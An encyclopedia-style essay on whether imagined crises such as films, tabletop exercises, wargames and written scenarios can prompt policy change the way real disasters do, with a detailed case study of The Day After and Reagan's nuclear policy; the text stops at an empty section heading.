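# Simulated and imagined crises as substitutes for real ones

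## How an imagined disaster could stand in for a real one

A simulated or imagined crisis is a disaster that people watch, read about or act out although it has not happened. Well-known cases include *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, and Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which former officials tried to contain a smallpox attack. Since 2025 researchers and policy groups have written and staged similar crises involving artificial intelligence. Some of these works are mainly meant to entertain or train staff, while others are meant to get governments to prepare for a disaster before it happens.

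Governments tend to reform after disasters, and an imagined disaster is meant to prompt them sooner. Lawmakers have many problems to deal with and usually neglect a danger that has hurt nobody lately. This pattern is grim but workable for floods and plane crashes, because society still functions afterward and can learn from them. It fails when the first disaster could kill millions of people or destroy the government that was supposed to learn from it, because reform would then come too late. Nuclear war is the most obvious example. A deliberately spread epidemic is another, and some AI researchers would add the loss of control over advanced AI.

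### Focusing events

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 as part of a theory that policy makers still use; Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) restates it. Kingdon described three parallel streams in government: problems that need attention, policies proposed as solutions, and politics, meaning who holds power and what the public mood is. Change becomes possible when the three meet, and a disaster can bring them together by drawing attention to a problem.

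Kingdon's category of focusing events included crises, powerful symbols and the personal experiences of policy makers, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster*. On that reading, a popular film could itself be a focusing event, and so could a policy maker's bad experience in a crisis exercise.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland found the idea of a "focusing event" too broad to study. In *After Disaster* (1997), he examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and set narrower conditions. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm a definable place or community or reveal the possibility of future harm to one, and the public and policy makers must learn of it at almost the same time. He called such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether a given disaster will have much effect. When one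 does, interest groups are often the reason. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that they work to widen the issue after an event or to contain it.

An imagined crisis meets these conditions poorly. A televised film reaches the public and officials on the same evening and suggests a future harm, but it causes none. An exercise behind closed doors also causes no harm, and the public does not see it. Both are therefore properly called substitutes.

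Simulated and imagined crises substitute for real ones like the spill that led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil into Alaskan waters. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill law, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with ending the deadlock. NOAA (2015), the American ocean and weather agency, recalls how images of oil-coated birds and sea otters shocked the country. The House passed a bill by 375 votes to 5 that November, both chambers approved the final version unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. Nearly everyone outside Alaska saw the disaster on a screen, much as they would have seen a film, but the oil was real and there was a company to blame for it.

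### Four kinds of substitute

Films and novels reach the most people. Anyone can watch or read one, and a film takes a couple of hours and a novel several evenings. The audience follows characters through the disaster without having to decide anything, and whatever they do about it afterwards is up to them.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based rehearsal in which participants play officials and decide how to respond to an unfolding fictional crisis. The players are often current or former officials, and the exercise lasts from a few hours to a couple of days. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US disaster-relief agency FEMA, distinguishes a basic form from an advanced one. In the basic form, the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced form, a facilitator keeps changing the situation with written messages, simulated telephone calls or video,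 and the players' decisions affect what happens next. In both forms, the players must discuss the problems in light of existing plans and legal powers, and suggest revisions. The organisers then write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what they recommend. In FEMA's exercise programme, the report comes with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions.

In a wargame, the choices of the players, and often those of an opposing team, change what happens next. Military officers are the traditional players, though companies and civilian agencies now run games too, and a game can last an afternoon or many days. Players must commit to a move and then deal with the result, which umpires or a rulebook determine. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) distinguishes the story that the designers provide from the story that the players create through their decisions.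 The distinction between a wargame and an advanced tabletop is not always clear, and Perla and McGrady count seminar-style tabletop sessions as games.

A written scenario is a detailed narrative of one possible future, meant to help people think rather than to predict with certainty. People usually read it alone, in an hour or an evening. It resembles a novel, but the reader's job is to check whether each step follows from the one before, find where they would predict something different, and ask what they would do if the story were right. It is easy to copy, and critics can correct it line by line.

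### Whether a substitute can work

The argument in favour starts from vividness, meaning how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a description of a danger is. People act on what they can picture. An official who has spent two days in a simulation deciding which cities get the last doses of a vaccine has a better idea of what an attack would involve than one who has only read that it has a one per cent chance of happening each year. Psychologists have tested the effect of vividness on film audiences, but most makers of imagined crises rely on an intuition that is older than those experiments.

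Perla and McGrady, who were analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the American military, suggest that readers first take in everything in a story as true and only afterwards sort out the invented parts. Readers sort less carefully, they suggest, when they have no need to act on what they have read. They cite an experiment in which students read one of two accounts of how George Washington became the first American president. Those who read the version written for suspense took longer to confirm that he had. Perla and McGrady concede that this proves little, and a slower answer to a question about Washington is indeed weak evidence that a story could change a defence budget. Their stronger point is that playing a game is closer to experience than reading is, because a player has to act on the fiction, defend a choice in front of colleagues and watch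 it go wrong. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming* says more bluntly that people who lose in games feel the loss. By this reasoning written scenarios should be the weakest of the four, and Perla and McGrady do say that simple scenario planning seldom causes any emotional stress.

The other half of the argument does not depend on emotion. A rehearsal exposes gaps, as when two agencies discover that each thought the other was in charge, or a health department learns that it has no legal power to close an airport. Real disasters expose the same gaps but do far more harm. Research that DeLeo and colleagues review suggests that a single disaster seldom opens the way to reform, but that the accumulated experience of several does. Where a danger has never materialised, repeated exercises may be the only way to accumulate that experience.

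But nobody gets hurt in an imagined disaster. A real disaster leaves survivors and bereaved families, who organise, testify and vote. It also exposes a failed policy, for which some official or company has to answer. In an exercise, the people who fail are only playing roles, and the report can be ignored. However, DeLeo and colleagues note that officials often escape blame for disasters by calling them unforeseeable. A published exercise removes that excuse in advance, which could give an official a reason to act, or a reason not to hold the exercise.

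Opponents can also dismiss an exercise as fiction, sometimes rightly. Perla and McGrady warn that a game built on wrong facts teaches wrong lessons forcefully, a criticism they make of Dark Winter. They also describe a subtler failure, "the sanitary fantasy", in which designers leave out whatever would embarrass them or their sponsors, so the exercise can expose only the gaps they are willing to imagine. Their example is a game about the Iraq war that has no room for anything like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Players may also resist the scenario, as in Urban Outbreak 2019, a Naval War College game discussed in Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*. Some argued about parts that did not match their own experience, even when experts in the room vouched for those parts.

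The objections are serious, but they tend to compare imagined crises with an idealised real one. Real disasters often change very little. School shootings in the United States draw wide attention but seldom lead to new policy. Congress passed eleven laws in response to Covid-19 between March and the autumn of 2020, but DeLeo and colleagues found that they dealt with relief and the immediate response, and none aimed to prevent a similar crisis. Imagined crises could match that record without prompting change every time.

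Of the two arguments in favour, the one about gaps looks stronger, since it does not depend on anyone being emotionally affected. But the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants in exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps.

### Five levels of effect

People who say a film or an exercise "worked" can mean very different things, so it helps to ask how far the influence of the imagined crisis reached. Suppose a mountain town depends on a single road tunnel, and its fire service holds a tabletop exercise about a lorry burning in the tunnel.

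1. Attention: more people notice or discuss the problem. The local newspaper covers the exercise and the council spends an evening on the tunnel. The tunnel's salience has gone up, which means only that it is on people's minds. They may still disagree about what to do.
2. Belief: people change their minds about how likely or how bad the danger is, or about the remedy. Councillors who assumed that drivers could walk out now accept that the smoke would reach them first.
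3. A formal decision: somebody with authority commits to something. The council votes money for ventilation fans.
4. A change carried out: the fans are in the tunnel and running, and the fire crews have trained with them.
5. A better result in a real event: three years later a lorry does catch fire, and people get out who would have died without the fans.

Any step can fail even if the one before it succeeded. The council may approve the money and then withdraw it in the next budget. DeLeo and colleagues argue that passing a law after a disaster is not evidence that anyone has learned from it, because many such laws just send more money to existing programmes. The levels also don't have to come in order. The fire chief could change the crews' drill the next morning, without a newspaper story or a vote. Changes can also be harmful. If the exercise got the airflow wrong, the new fans may push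 smoke towards the people trying to leave.

The evidence is thinner towards the bottom of the list. Showing that an exercise led to a better result requires a real disaster of the right kind and a defensible guess about how it would have gone without the exercise. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) describe the evidence that exercises improve the response to real major incidents as limited. Their own study of the Manchester Arena bombing used a survey of health workers who had responded to the attack, followed by interviews, so its findings rest on the responders' own accounts. Countries that had exercised together reported that it improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, but this evidence is also self-reported. Evaluations often cover only the exercise itself. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public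 health emergency preparedness exercises*, a 2025 review, 10 of the 15 articles described and evaluated a single exercise.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Leaders who are already worried choose worrying films, so when a president watches a frightening film and later changes policy, the film may not be the cause. Exercises have the same problem, because organisers tend to invite people who already care about the subject and the uninterested decline. A student paper on MIT OpenCourseWare summarises Kingdon as finding that symbols and personal experiences mostly reinforce concerns that policy makers already hold. If that is right, an imagined crisis may speed up or strengthen a decision that was already forming, which is a real effect but a much smaller one than causing the decision.

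Real events in the same months also make it hard to tell how much a crisis, real or imagined, influenced policy. This is true even of the Exxon Valdez spill and the Oil Pollution Act. According to the timeline in NOAA's *30 Years Ago*, a member of the House introduced the bill on 16 March 1989, eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and ten more spills followed before the president signed it. The Exxon Valdez probably still deserves most of the credit, given how long Congress had been stuck. The influence of a television film will be harder to separate from other events than that of the largest American oil spill of its time. Film-makers and exercise designers pick subjects that are already in the news, so the same headlines may have led to both the film and the policy.

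Accounts of these effects often come from people with a stake in them. A director benefits from being credited with changing history. Organisers of exercises need funding for the next one, and they usually write the after-action report themselves. Perla and McGrady may well be right that the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but they design games for a living. Some officials enjoy telling how a story opened their eyes, while others would hate to admit that television influenced their decisions.

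A diary entry from the same night avoids these problems better than an interview twenty years later. The evidence is also stronger if the change matches something specific in the film or exercise that was not already in anyone's plans, or if similar officials who never saw it behaved differently. For exercises, the simplest improvement is to ask participants what they think before they start. One study in the 2025 review did this for a virtual tabletop exercise on emergencies involving children, surveying participants before and after the exercise, then again one month and six months later.

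## The Day After and Reagan's nuclear policy

*The Day After* follows people in Kansas and Missouri through the first weeks of a nuclear war. The American network ABC broadcast it on Sunday 20 November 1983 to about 100 million viewers, which, according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), made it the most-watched television film in history. President Ronald Reagan had seen a tape of it six weeks earlier. Within months he was speaking about the Soviet Union in a friendlier way, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Many writers have told these events as one story, in which a film about an imaginary war made a real one less likely. Reagan kept a diary and some of his staff's papers are now public, so this story can be tested against better evidence than most claims about what a film achieved.

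### The film

The war begins over Berlin, and viewers learn about it as the characters do, from bits of radio and television news. East Germany blockades West Berlin, and NATO tries to break through. When Soviet forces push into West Germany, NATO explodes three nuclear warheads over them. A Soviet weapon destroys NATO's headquarters in Brussels, and soon each superpower launches hundreds of long-range missiles at the other. Nicholas Meyer, the director, left it unclear which superpower was to blame.

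None of the main characters in *The Day After* has any say in the war. Russell Oakes is a Kansas City doctor whose daughter is about to leave home. The Dahlbergs are farmers preparing for a wedding. Billy McCoy is an airman at a missile silo who deserts his post to look for his wife. American missiles rise out of the fields, and people who see them realise Soviet missiles must be coming.

Kansas City is destroyed within minutes, and the rest of the film mostly follows survivors in and around Lawrence, a nearby university town. The hospital runs short of supplies. McCoy loses his teeth and hair and dies of radiation sickness. The government wants farmers to scrape the contaminated soil off their fields and start planting again, but they scoff. Squatters kill Jim Dahlberg on his land. At the end Oakes, who is dying, finds strangers living in the ruins of his house and tries to drive them off,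 then breaks down while one of them comforts him. The film-makers warned in a closing caption that a real war would be worse.

The survivors also hear from their president, who announces a ceasefire over the radio, says that America has not surrendered and thanks them for their patience. MERIP's *From the Editors* (1983), an editorial in an American magazine about the Middle East, quotes one angry listener's reaction, "Is that all he's got to say?"

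Overpeck, a media historian, points out that nearly all the characters are white, Christian and comfortably off, and that none expresses a political opinion. ABC wanted to reach "ordinary Americans" and assumed they were like this. But the film did contradict the government on one point. Some of Reagan's appointees had tried to calm the public by suggesting that people could survive a nuclear war with simple preparations. T. K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, had recommended a ditch covered with doors and dirt, and said that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels. The scenes of the Dahlbergs in their cellar probably made such advice unconvincing to viewers.

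### How ABC came to make it

Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, had the idea for *The Day After* after watching *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Jimmy Carter was still president, so the film didn't begin as a response to Reagan. Stoddard planned a four-hour miniseries and commissioned Edward Hume, an experienced television writer, to write it.

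ABC always called the project apolitical. Overpeck checked this against the list of sources that the network gave out with its press release. Hume had relied on books and films by opponents of the arms race, such as Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, and on two government studies that described the destruction in detail. The Defense Department offered to help with the production only if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war, and the film-makers refused. But they also dropped a reference to the Pershing missiles that the United States was about to deploy in West Germany, a reference that supporters of nuclear deterrence considered inflammatory.

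Meyer had just directed the second *Star Trek* film, and by his own account he was roughly the fourth director ABC approached. The network removed him after a quarrel over cuts, tried other editors and then brought him back. He was less careful than Stoddard about the official line and told reporters that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar".

Advertisers were nervous. ABC had hoped to charge $135,000 for each thirty-second spot and reportedly had to accept less, though Overpeck found that it sold every spot. Conservative critics were urging boycotts, so the network kept the buyers' names secret.

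The film became a political event before it aired. Activists in the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, obtained bootleg copies, organised viewing parties, wrote discussion guides and trained members to give interviews. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. In Lawrence, over 500 people attended a candlelight vigil, and the mayor offered the town as a site for disarmament talks between Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Overpeck concludes that the film drew many people into the argument about nuclear weapons but did little to change public opinion on a freeze.

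### What Reagan wrote at Camp David

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983. David Craig, a communication professor who has written a book about the film, reports in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War* (2023) that Reagan had asked to see it despite his chief of staff's objections.

In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan wrote that the film was "powerfully done", "all $7 mil. worth", and that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 advertising spots, and he could see why. He couldn't tell whether the film would help the "anti nukes". He concluded from it that the country had "to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

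Reagan did not write in his diary that day that the film had changed his mind about nuclear war, although encyclopaedia entries and anniversary articles often claim he did. The words "deeply affected" are also missing from the entry, although they are popularly attributed to it, as in the Arms Control Association's review of Craig's book, *Apocalypse Television*.

"Greatly depressed" is still a strong phrase for a man who had spent decades in show business and knew how films get their effects, and the film plainly affected him. But he drew a conclusion he already held before he watched it at Camp David. He had argued since before his election that a strong nuclear force kept the peace. Both supporters and opponents of a freeze could have written the other half of the sentence, about never having a nuclear war.

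The diary alone can't settle the matter, because people are sometimes shaken by an experience and change their behaviour three months later without connecting the two.

### The plan to "take it over"

The White House staff took the film seriously, mainly as a threat to public support. On 3 November Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, sent a memorandum about the film to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers. Hopkins (1983) called it "well-done and powerful" and expected it to significantly affect public opinion. He recommended that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the broadcast and attached a draft.

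In the draft, Reagan would have said that the film showed why the superpowers needed to reduce their arsenals and eventually dismantle them. He would have blamed the Soviet Union for the lack of an agreement and rejected a freeze, arguing that everything in the film could still happen with the existing weapons. He would have ended by asking Americans to keep up a powerful deterrent until there was an agreement.

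Hopkins also drafted a newspaper article telling conservatives not to mock the film's dialogue, attack ABC, complain about political bias, deny that nuclear war was possible or quibble over how many it would kill. He wrote that the film had shown that a nuclear war was not winnable, so the question could now be put to rest. This was a striking thing for a Reagan official to write in 1983, but the remedy he proposed was the existing policy.

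In the same memorandum he advised that Meese and the president see the film as soon as possible if they had not already. More than three weeks after the screening at Camp David, the aide drafting the president's response did not know that it had taken place. Reagan doesn't seem to have talked widely about his reaction that morning when he returned to Washington.

Reagan did not give the speech. Instead, George Shultz, the secretary of state, went on ABC immediately after the film. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" and use it to argue that the government must "keep on doing what we're doing". That is hard to reconcile with a conversion five weeks earlier. After the broadcast he made the same argument in public, saying that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already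 know", according to a post by the Cold War Research Network.

Opinions differ on how well the plan worked. The editors at MERIP found Shultz unconvincing and thought he looked as though he had just walked off the set. The historian Adrian Hänni thought the wider campaign was a success. According to a summary of *A chance for a propaganda coup?* (Hänni, 2016), the administration moved the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to ways of preventing one, where conservatives had more to say.

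### From the "evil empire" to the INF Treaty

Historians use the term "Reagan reversal" for the shift in Reagan's tone and policy towards the Soviet Union around the start of 1984. The political scientist Beth Fischer made the term popular in a 1997 book, arguing that the shift came more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow and so could not have been a response to him. The film has to compete with everything else that happened in those months:

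- **8 March 1983:** Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelical Christians.
- **23 March:** He announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down missiles in flight.
- **June:** Senior American officials take part in Proud Prophet, a secret nuclear wargame.
- **1 September:** A Soviet fighter shoots down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board.
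- **26 September:** A Soviet warning system mistakenly reports incoming American missiles, and the duty officer correctly judges it a false alarm.
- **10 October:** Reagan watches *The Day After*.
- **23 to 25 October:** A suicide bomber kills 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and two days later American troops invade Grenada.
- **7 to 11 November:** NATO holds Able Archer 83, an exercise in ordering the use of nuclear weapons.
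- **18 November:** Reagan receives a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war.
- **20 November:** ABC broadcasts the film.
- **23 November:** The first Pershing II missiles arrive in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks on missiles in Europe.
- **16 January 1984:** Reagan gives a conciliatory televised speech about the Soviet Union.
- **March 1985:** Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader.
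- **October 1986:** Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik, Iceland, and fail to reach an agreement.
- **8 December 1987:** They sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington.

In the January speech Reagan said that the two countries had a common interest in avoiding war and reducing their arsenals. He ended with a story of his own about a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, who shelter from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and find that they have plenty to talk about. The tone was much more conciliatory than when he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". But the Pershing missiles had gone to West Germany on schedule three days after the broadcast, so the film did not change the most urgent nuclear decision of the time.

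### Reagan before the film

The simplest rival explanation is that Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons. In November 1981 he proposed eliminating all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal at the time, but it became the basis of the 1987 INF Treaty. In a radio address in April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, which he repeated for the rest of his presidency. Even in the "evil empire" speech, he called for the world's nuclear arsenals to be reduced and one day eliminated.

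Reagan's plans included the central provision of the INF Treaty two years before he saw *The Day After*, which greatly weakens the claim that the film led to the treaty. The later change was mostly on the Soviet side, where Gorbachev was willing to accept the provision.

Reagan was also talking to the Soviet government before October 1983. In February he had a long private meeting with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and his closest ally, held a seminar with academics and officials that September and decided she wanted more contact with Moscow. The film did not influence her decision, which suggests that hard-line Western leaders were already considering the idea.

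### Ivy League 82 and Proud Prophet

Reagan had already watched a simulated destruction of the United States in March 1982, nineteen months before he saw the film. The exercise, Ivy League 82, rehearsed the government's response to a Soviet nuclear attack, with former secretary of state William Rogers playing the president. Reagan sat in the White House Situation Room for part of it and watched red dots, each marking a nuclear explosion, spread over a map of the country. Thomas Reed, a National Security Council staff member who was there, later wrote that Reagan learned that day what a Soviet attack would mean. Reed published this recollection in 2004, some twenty years after the event, but the exercise is at least as good a candidate as the film for the moment when nuclear war became real to Reagan.

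In one respect it was very like a film. Reagan was watching someone else play the president and did not have to decide anything.

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a wargame called Proud Prophet. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly took part, and the players used real American war plans. In the game, limited nuclear strikes meant to persuade the other side to stop led to a full-scale exchange that killed half a billion people. Bracken says the result discredited several ideas about fighting a controlled nuclear war.

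Reagan did not play in the war game. Any influence on him would have come through Weinberger and Vessey, who briefed him on the war plan that November. Such influence is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened, and much of the game's record is still secret.

### The war-plan briefing

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the American plan for nuclear war, specifying which targets the United States would hit and with which weapons. Historians usually take it to be the "complete plan in the event of a nuclear attack" that Weinberger and Vessey described to Reagan on 18 November. Reagan called the briefing "a most sobering experience".

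Craig places this meeting shortly after the screening at Camp David and presents the two together as causes of the reversal. Reagan had asked for the briefing before the film was made, though readers of Craig's account could easily infer that the film prompted his request. He wrote in his diary that the Chiefs had been working on the plan for two years, in reply to a request he had made in October 1981. Hume was still working on the script then.

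Craig also quotes Reagan as saying that the briefing resembled the film and described events that could end civilisation. Only the words about a sobering experience appear in that day's diary entry. The rest comes from Reagan's 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, where he also wrote that some people at the Pentagon still thought a nuclear war was winnable and that he thought they were crazy.

The memoir supports the more modest and probably true claim that the film helped Reagan picture what the briefing described. Officers showed him numbers and targets, and he had recently seen in the film what an attack on one of those targets would look like from the ground. Without the film, he would have had the same briefing on the same day but might have found it a little less vivid.

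### The Korean airliner

The destruction of the Korean airliner on 1 September at first made Reagan angrier. He called it a crime against humanity, and conservative commentators took it as proof that he had been right about the Soviet Union. In his memoir he also concluded that if a Soviet pilot could mistake an airliner for a military plane, someone with access to nuclear weapons might make a worse mistake.

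Soviet officials privately said the shootdown was a mistake. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, told the chief of the East German secret police that same month that the Soviets would not have shot the plane down if they had known what it was. The incident was a real focusing event of the kind that filmmakers try to imitate, and it strengthened the case both for confronting Moscow and for talking to it.

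### Whether Able Archer caused a Soviet scare

Able Archer 83 was an imagined crisis. NATO officers at their headquarters practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. In the script, fighting spreads from the Middle East, Soviet troops invade West Germany, and NATO responds with a few nuclear strikes and then an all-out attack. Some historians believe that Soviet leaders suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first. If these historians are right, Able Archer may have changed the Cold War more than any other imagined crisis, by frightening Soviet leaders, who were not its intended audience.

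The story reached the public through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. In a 1990 book he described urgent telegrams sent from Moscow on either 8 or 9 November (he could not remember which). He connected them with Project RYaN, an effort by Soviet-bloc intelligence services to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Later writers built on his account, and by 2018 several popular books said the world had come close to nuclear war.

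The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, thinks that nearly all of the war-scare account rests on Gordievsky's memory. In the archives of former Soviet allies, he found that RYaN was little more than a research project in November 1983 and far from able to sound an alarm. In memoirs and interviews, Kryuchkov and other Soviet officials treated the shooting down of the Korean airliner as the dangerous moment of those years and did not mention Able Archer. Miles also notes that historians who use Eastern European archives tend to be more sceptical about the scare than those who depend on Western documents.

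Soviet military activity offers some evidence that the fear was genuine. In a May 1984 estimate published in Jones (2013), *The 1983 War Scare*, American intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet Union had responded to the exercise with more intelligence flights and had placed air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. They nevertheless judged that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war. A month later William Casey, the director of the CIA, told Reagan that some of the Soviet measures were costly, which made Soviet expressions of fear look more genuine than intelligence reports had allowed. In 1990 a presidential advisory board went further and concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

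The National Security Archive (2018), a research group where Jones worked, later published Soviet testimony that nuclear forces had gone on "combat alert" during the exercise. The group accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Neither has evidence that Moscow was about to launch, and the raised readiness of Soviet aircraft is well documented. They disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. An air force can go on alert because its commanders are cautious, so the alert is weak evidence of what Andropov believed. Miles is more convincing on whether there was a near miss. His case about fear is strong but not conclusive, because the KGB's archives have never been generally open to researchers. Craig's picture of Andropov in a hospital bed with a trembling finger on the nuclear controls goes well beyond what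 either side can support.

What happened in Moscow, however, matters less to the Reagan reversal than what Reagan was told about it and when. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, told Jones in 2009 that the president had been thinking about the Soviet reaction during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. That is another late recollection, but some of Reagan's writing fits it. On 16 November he recorded a discussion with Shultz about setting up a channel to the Soviet government outside the normal bureaucracy. Two days later, in the same entry in which he planned to take over the film, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them.

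Reagan did not mention Able Archer in either place, and the intelligence agencies were still arguing about the exercise the following summer. In June 1984 he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" and that he wanted to meet the Soviet leader face to face. He had already given the January speech by then, so the war scare helps explain why he became so keen on a meeting but explains the speech less well, unless McFarlane's recollection is accurate.

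### What the film can take credit for

Meyer and Craig, the two people most identified with the claim that *The Day After* changed history, disagree about what it changed. Meyer writes in *Twelve Words That Changed My Life* that Reagan came to power believing a nuclear war could be won and that the film stunned him. Craig describes Reagan as a secret nuclear abolitionist whose staff hid his views for political reasons. In Craig's account, the film and the other events of that autumn brought out beliefs Reagan already held.

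Craig's account of Reagan fits the documents much better than Meyer's, which conflicts with the 1982 radio address and the 1981 missile proposal. Meyer's essay also contains smaller errors. He writes that Reagan signed the treaty in Iceland, where the two leaders left without an agreement, and he recalls that nearly all the sponsors withdrew, although ABC sold every advertising slot. These are ordinary lapses of memory, but they matter because he is the main witness for the claim.

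If Craig is right that Reagan was already a nuclear abolitionist, *The Day After* had less influence on him, since he had also sat through Ivy League 82 and knew how terrible nuclear war would be. Craig still credits the film with a part in a "stark reversal", but he cites no document from those months in which Reagan or an aide connects a change of policy to it. There is such a record for *WarGames*, a thriller about a young hacker who nearly starts a nuclear war. After seeing it, Reagan asked his generals about it, and a directive followed.

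In *'Can anybody hear us?'* (Brunet and Fryers, 2023), Luc-André Brunet, a historian at the Open University, thinks it an exaggeration to say that the film altered the course of the Cold War, and calls it "one factor among many". This is sensible, but it leaves open how large a factor the film was. Reagan's own explanation, in the January speech, was that America had rebuilt its strength and could now negotiate with confidence, and fear played hardly any part in it. It was also the start of an election year, and voters considered Reagan too warlike, so he had good reason to sound peaceful regardless of the film.

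The evidence suggests that the film affected Reagan's feelings, and possibly his sense of urgency, but not his policy. Its clearest effect on government action was the campaign to use it in support of the policy that Hume and Meyer opposed. Miles found that Erich Honecker, the East German leader, brought up the film in January 1986 while discussing arms control with visiting members of Congress. Soviet television broadcast it in 1987, when the negotiations were already well under way.

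### The telegram

After the summit with Gorbachev, the story goes, Reagan or his administration sent Meyer a telegram that read, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." If the telegram were real, it would change this picture, because it is the only known White House statement that gives the film any credit for the treaty.

The telegram's reported wording goes back at least to a November 2003 article in the *Lawrence Journal-World*, the newspaper of the town where the film is set. The article marked the film's twentieth anniversary and appeared sixteen years after the treaty. Since the message was private, the paper almost certainly learned of it from Meyer or someone he had told, and nobody seems to have produced the telegram.

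Meyer then withdrew the story in a 2010 interview, saying that the telegram was a myth and that the sentiment came from a letter a friend had written to him. He also suggested that the tale might have started with editing notes on the film that arrived from the White House during production, perhaps as a joke. In his more recent essay he claims credit for changing Reagan's mind and doesn't mention the telegram.

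## What vivid films do to the people who watch them

Reagan was one of about 100 million people who watched *The Day After*. ABC had announced the date well in advance, so dozens of research teams were able to question Americans before and after the broadcast. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed their work three years later in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). According to her review, the film made people think more about nuclear war for a few weeks and gave them a bleaker picture of it, but did not change what they wanted their government to do.

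Later studies have mostly upheld the finding about policy. Researchers disagree about whether the film left people feeling helpless, and about how much of the effect came from the film rather than the publicity around it.

### What Americans believed beforehand

Most Americans already expected a nuclear war to be terrible. In the 1950s about 40 per cent rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, and by 1983 about 70 per cent did. About 77 per cent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if both superpowers took part. Yet Americans seldom worried about nuclear war and did almost nothing about it.

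When Fiske and her colleagues asked people in a telephone survey to describe a nuclear war, the answers had about twice as much abstract content as concrete content, and more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human suffering. A film about a hospital running out of supplies could therefore help people imagine that suffering, but it could do little to make them more opposed to nuclear war because they already strongly opposed it.

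It is harder to say whether fear was already falling when the film appeared. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a master's thesis, pooled 44 polling questions from 1980 to 1991 about whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The average share of respondents who expected a nuclear war was 40 per cent in 1982, between 38 and 39 per cent in 1983, and 22.5 per cent in 1991. The long decline looks real, but the drop between 1982 and 1983 is too small to mean much, especially as the averages combine questions about the next few years with questions about whether war would ever happen.

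Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Underwood (2011), in *The Apocalypse will be Televised*, describes what seems to be the same poll, but says people expected the war in their lifetime. Her version is easier to believe, because only 40 per cent thought a nuclear war likely in the next decade in a Gallup poll taken as the film came out in 1983, cited in The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*. Comparing Overpeck's figure with Gallup's would suggest a sharp fall in fear that may never have happened.

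The best evidence comes from a polling firm that asked voters several times, in identical words, whether the possibility of nuclear war worried them a lot, a little or not at all. In June 1983, 51 per cent said "a lot". That rose to 59 per cent in late September, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, and 60 per cent in early December, less than three weeks after *The Day After* was shown. Worry therefore rose by eight points over a summer that ended with a real disaster, and by one point over the period that included the film.

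Powell suggests that people were already as worried as they were going to get. Worry might also have dropped back by December without the film, in which case the film's effect was larger than one point. Either way, the comparison gives little support to the idea that imagined disasters can replace real ones.

### The survey on the night

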